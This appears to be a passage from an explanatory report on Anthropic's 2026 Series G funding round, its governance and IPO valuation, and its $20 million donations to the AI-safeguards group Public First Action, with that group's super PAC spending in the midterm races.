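Anthropic raised the money while investors were selling shares in older software companies. In January it had launched Cowork, a version of Claude for office work, and then added eleven plugins for particular jobs, such as legal work. In early February shares in software and legal-information companies, including Thomson Reuters and RELX, fell sharply. Investors feared that businesses would use AI for work they had been paying these companies to support.

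The plugins were open-source add-ons to an existing product and had hardly had time to take customers from anyone. Investors sold because of what they expected might follow, and much of Anthropic's valuation also rested on expectations about the future.

This bet could also lose Anthropic customers, because many software companies buy its AI and have a reason to switch suppliers when it enters their markets. Sacra cites a Forbes report from November 2026 that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its AI model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

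### What investors can control

According to Forge, if Anthropic was sold or wound up, Series G investors had a standard right to recover the purchase price of their shares before ordinary shareholders received anything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, so the investors did not get control of the board.

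According to Anthropic's securities filing (*Form S-1*, 2026), the Trust is meant to help ensure that the company balances shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Shareholders can't replace the Trust's directors if they think the company is giving up too much profit for safety.

The stock market listing in November limited investors further. Anthropic planned to issue a special share just before the listing to a company owned by its seven co-founders, carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent.

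Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also limiting the Trust's power, because the founders and employees together can overrule it. He thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, outside investors have little formal control, but the founders have more than the Trust's role on the board suggests.

Investors can still influence Anthropic through funding. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to grow quickly regardless of how its directors are chosen.

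### Money from Gulf states

Two of the Series G investors have ties to Gulf governments. MGX, which co-led the round, is an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, and the Qatar Investment Authority is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The Qatari fund had also taken part in Series F. Anthropic did not disclose how much either invested in Series G.

The main objection is that such investments let authoritarian governments profit from a technology that Dario Amodei has said democracies should lead, and might give those governments influence over it. Amodei had answered this before Series G, in a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He conceded that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without that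 money. He wanted the investments to be purely financial, so that the funds would gain no direct power over the company.

The Trust's role on the board supports the last part of this answer, because a minority investor can't choose most of the directors. But an investor whose money the company may want again can still have informal influence, a danger Amodei acknowledged.

Anthropic probably needs any one fund less now than it did then. Rijo reports that by the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Forge's list of key investors in the next round, in May, includes neither MGX nor the Qatari fund, though the list may be incomplete. But according to Sacra, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, some running to 2045, so it may well need outside money again.

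### The valuation since February

| Date | Event | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion |

In May, three and a half months after the Series G investors paid $259.14 a share, new investors paid $589.01, more than twice as much.

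Anthropic's growth slowed over the summer. Revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, to $16.956 billion, after rising 144 percent in the second, and the company returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and to users' dislike of several Claude models. AI shares were also falling when Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 for its listing. The top of the range valued the company at $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

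Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price its IPO at $83 a share. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the valuation at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised more than any previous IPO, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

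Buyers in November paid a lower multiple of revenue than the Series G investors had. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, so the $1.5 trillion valuation was about 19 times revenue, compared with 27 times in February. Since February, the valuation had roughly quadrupled, but run-rate revenue had grown almost sixfold.

On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed just above $97, 17 percent over the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation than the one at the offer price, apparently because it counts only shares already issued. Within four trading days the price had dropped below $83 (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*). It recovered to $91.88 on 4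 December, after rising 11 percent that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*). At the fully diluted share count used at the listing, that price values Anthropic at about $1.66 trillion, more than four times its Series G valuation.

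## The $20 million donation to Public First Action

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded the group in November 2025. Its main opponent was Leading the Future, a political network with money from OpenAI's president and venture capitalists. The United States had no federal framework for AI safety, and voters were due to elect a new Congress in November 2026.

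### How the group and its super PACs work

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit named after a section of the US tax code. It may lobby, run ads about policy and do some election work, provided that election work isn't its primary activity, which usually means less than half of its spending. It does not have to name its donors. A super PAC, by contrast, is a political committee that exists to influence elections. It may spend without limit on ads for or against candidates, but it may not give them money or coordinate with them, and it must regularly disclose its donors.

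In February the group had ties to two super PACs, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*. Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats. A third, Public First PAC, is bipartisan. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that this PAC has spent nothing directly on races. It mostly passes its money to the other two.

A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the non-profit as the donor, so the public can't see the original source of the money. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned about this route before the donation. Anthropic was a federal contractor, with a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Federal law bars contractors from giving to federal candidates, parties or political committees, but they may give to a 501(c)(4).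 Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen said that earmarking such a gift for a super PAC would break the law, but that the authorities rarely enforce it.

Anthropic disclosed its gift, but Public First Action has kept most of its other donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to one of the group's super PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The arrangement is standard, but voters can't tell who else with a stake in AI policy is paying for the group's ads.

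### Four policies, and the dispute over state laws

Anthropic (2026) named four policies that the group would support:

1. Transparency rules that let the public see how frontier AI companies, those building the most powerful models, manage risks.
2. A strong federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.
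3. Export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals.
4. Targeted rules on the most immediate serious risks, which Anthropic identified as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic also cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It argued that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side.

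It mainly meant Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network too has one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

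When Anthropic made its donation, Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the group had $70 million on hand and promises of tens of millions more. Some of those promises seem not to have been kept. By the end of June, the group's filings still showed only $75 million raised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

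Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Gage (2026) adds in *The AI Factions* that they think regulation entrenches established companies.

Both networks therefore wanted a federal law, but they disagreed about what it should contain and when it should override state laws. Anthropic's condition would keep state laws in force until Congress passed something stronger. The argument about a patchwork supports uniform rules, which would be simpler for companies that operate in every state whether the rules were strict or light. The argument about China is more relevant to how strict the rules should be, because strict rules could slow American developers even if they were uniform.

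### The charge of self-interest

The claim that regulation protects established companies also applies to Anthropic. During the quarrel over advertising, Altman had accused the company of wanting to write the rules for AI. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and could pay for tests, lawyers and reports that a start-up might not be able to afford. It also already published system cards and a safety policy, so a transparency law could require more new work from some competitors than from Anthropic.

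Anthropic replied that the policies were not for its own benefit, because effective governance meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, saying that transparency rules should apply only to companies that build the most powerful and dangerous models.

That exemption answers the worry about start-ups well, but it doesn't apply to everything Anthropic asked for. Chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In July Anthropic also called for action against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model without permission. Security concerns may justify these measures, but they would also protect Anthropic's business.

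Some of Anthropic's other requests could cost it money. Its 2026 legislative proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, would let governments check AI companies' safety claims, fine the companies and ultimately slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic is one of the few companies that build such models. Its commercial interests therefore explain some parts of its programme better than others.

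### What the money could be used for

In February many news reports assumed that the $20 million would help candidates, and Birnbaum's report for Bloomberg had this in its headline. The assumption was reasonable, because on the same day Public First Action announced an ad campaign for Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, and Defending Our Values announced one for Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska seeking re-election. Anthropic said in its announcement that the group would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention any restriction on election spending.

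About two months later, in mid-April, a spokesperson told Transformer that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that neither Anthropic nor the group had disclosed this before, and that Anthropic did so only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by contractors. That ban also concerns federal elections, so it may be the reason for the restriction.

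Anthropic described a broader limit on 21 July, when it announced a second gift of $20 million. Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither donation could pay for efforts to elect or defeat a candidate, including in state and local races. The April statement didn't specify whether the first gift could help a candidate for state office, such as Blackburn. Anthropic has described the terms but not quoted them, so it isn't clear whether the first gift had the broader limit from the start.

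The February reports were therefore wrong about how the group could use the money. Anthropic did not correct the mistake for two months, and Transformer argued that this probably helped Public First because it made the group look like a credible match for Leading the Future. That impression could attract other donors and reassure politicians who wanted to support regulation.

The restriction also allows ads that come close to electioneering. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging people to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, it might not count as political activity under tax rules. The Federal Election Commission's database page *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* lists the group as a filer of electioneering communications, which are broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before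 an election, whether or not they ask for votes. The page does not show whether Anthropic's money paid for any of these ads.

### Did the gift free other money for campaigns?

A restricted gift can help a campaign indirectly. If Public First Action would have spent $20 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gift could free $20 million from other donors for elections. If the group would otherwise have spent less on education, the gift freed less money, or none.

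The tax rules create a second indirect effect. If a group must spend less than half its money on elections, it must spend less on elections than on everything else. Each dollar it spends on education therefore allows almost one more dollar of election spending. If the group spent all $40 million from Anthropic on education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

By 30 September Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Transformer's tracker, and $1 million to Public First PAC. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political spending by technology companies, lists $5.1 million raised by Defending Our Values. Even if all of that came from Public First Action, its transfers to the three groups would total about $21.5 million.

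The group said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so more than $60 million had come from others. That money alone would have covered the transfers nearly three times over, and would have allowed almost $30 million of election spending under the half-and-half rule.

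On these figures, the group did not need Anthropic's gifts to fund its super PACs. The gifts probably still freed some money, because they gave the group less reason to spend unrestricted donations on education. Outsiders can't tell how much without seeing the group's budget and the conditions that other donors set.

Anthropic's employees funded election work, which the law allows employees of contractors to do. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC in May. He and four colleagues gave about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million it raised by the end of September. Public First PAC passed $4.05 million to Jobs and Democracy. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) dates most of those transfers to the second quarter, when the super PAC was backing a candidate in the year's most expensive House primary.

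### AnthroPAC and the dispute with the Pentagon

On 3 April Anthropic registered its own political committee, AnthroPAC. Unlike a super PAC, it can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the committee would support both parties and take only voluntary contributions from employees, which federal law caps at $5,000 per person a year. Many large companies have such committees. Matching Amodei's single donation to Public First PAC would take the maximum contribution from 200 employees.

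Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. In late February the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it restricted the use of Claude in autonomous weapons, and Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, according to *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics* (Oramas, 2026). Anthropic called the move retaliation. Decrypt's *AI Giant Anthropic Files to Launch 'AnthroPAC' Amid Clash With Trump Administration* reported that in late March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked enforcement of the label, finding that the government had probably violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Her order was a preliminary injunction and did not settle the case.

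### Where the two networks met

The largest contest between the networks was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

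Leading the Future had defeated a prominent opponent while spending little more than half as much as Public First. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not put an opponent of regulation in the seat. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42 percent of their spending in all primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

They backed opposing candidates again in November in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future's candidate won. The table lists that race and others in which one of the networks spent money, with figures from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua, Gage and White, 2026).

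| November race | Network and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
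| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

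The candidates' parties explain these results better than the networks' support does. In every race in the table between a Democrat and a Republican, the Democrat won, whichever network had helped. Ricketts faced an independent. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so these races don't show that either network's money made the difference.

Overall win rates are not much more informative. White points out that crypto and AI super PACs often give small sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and raises their win rate. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

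By Gage's count, AI super PACs that favour safeguards spent $44.4 million over the whole cycle, compared with $27.9 million by those that favour light regulation. This was a surprise, since Transformer had suggested in April that Public First might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups outside the Public First network, some of them funded by technology workers and teachers' unions.

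In a poll cited in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opposition to data centres is not the same as support for Anthropic's four policies, none of which would limit data centre construction. Anthropic needs data centres too, so this opposition could hurt it as much as its competitors.

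Anthropic's donations to Public First Action still totaled $40 million after the election. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left and said it was looking ahead to 2028. Altman, whose company's president had helped fund Leading the Future, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
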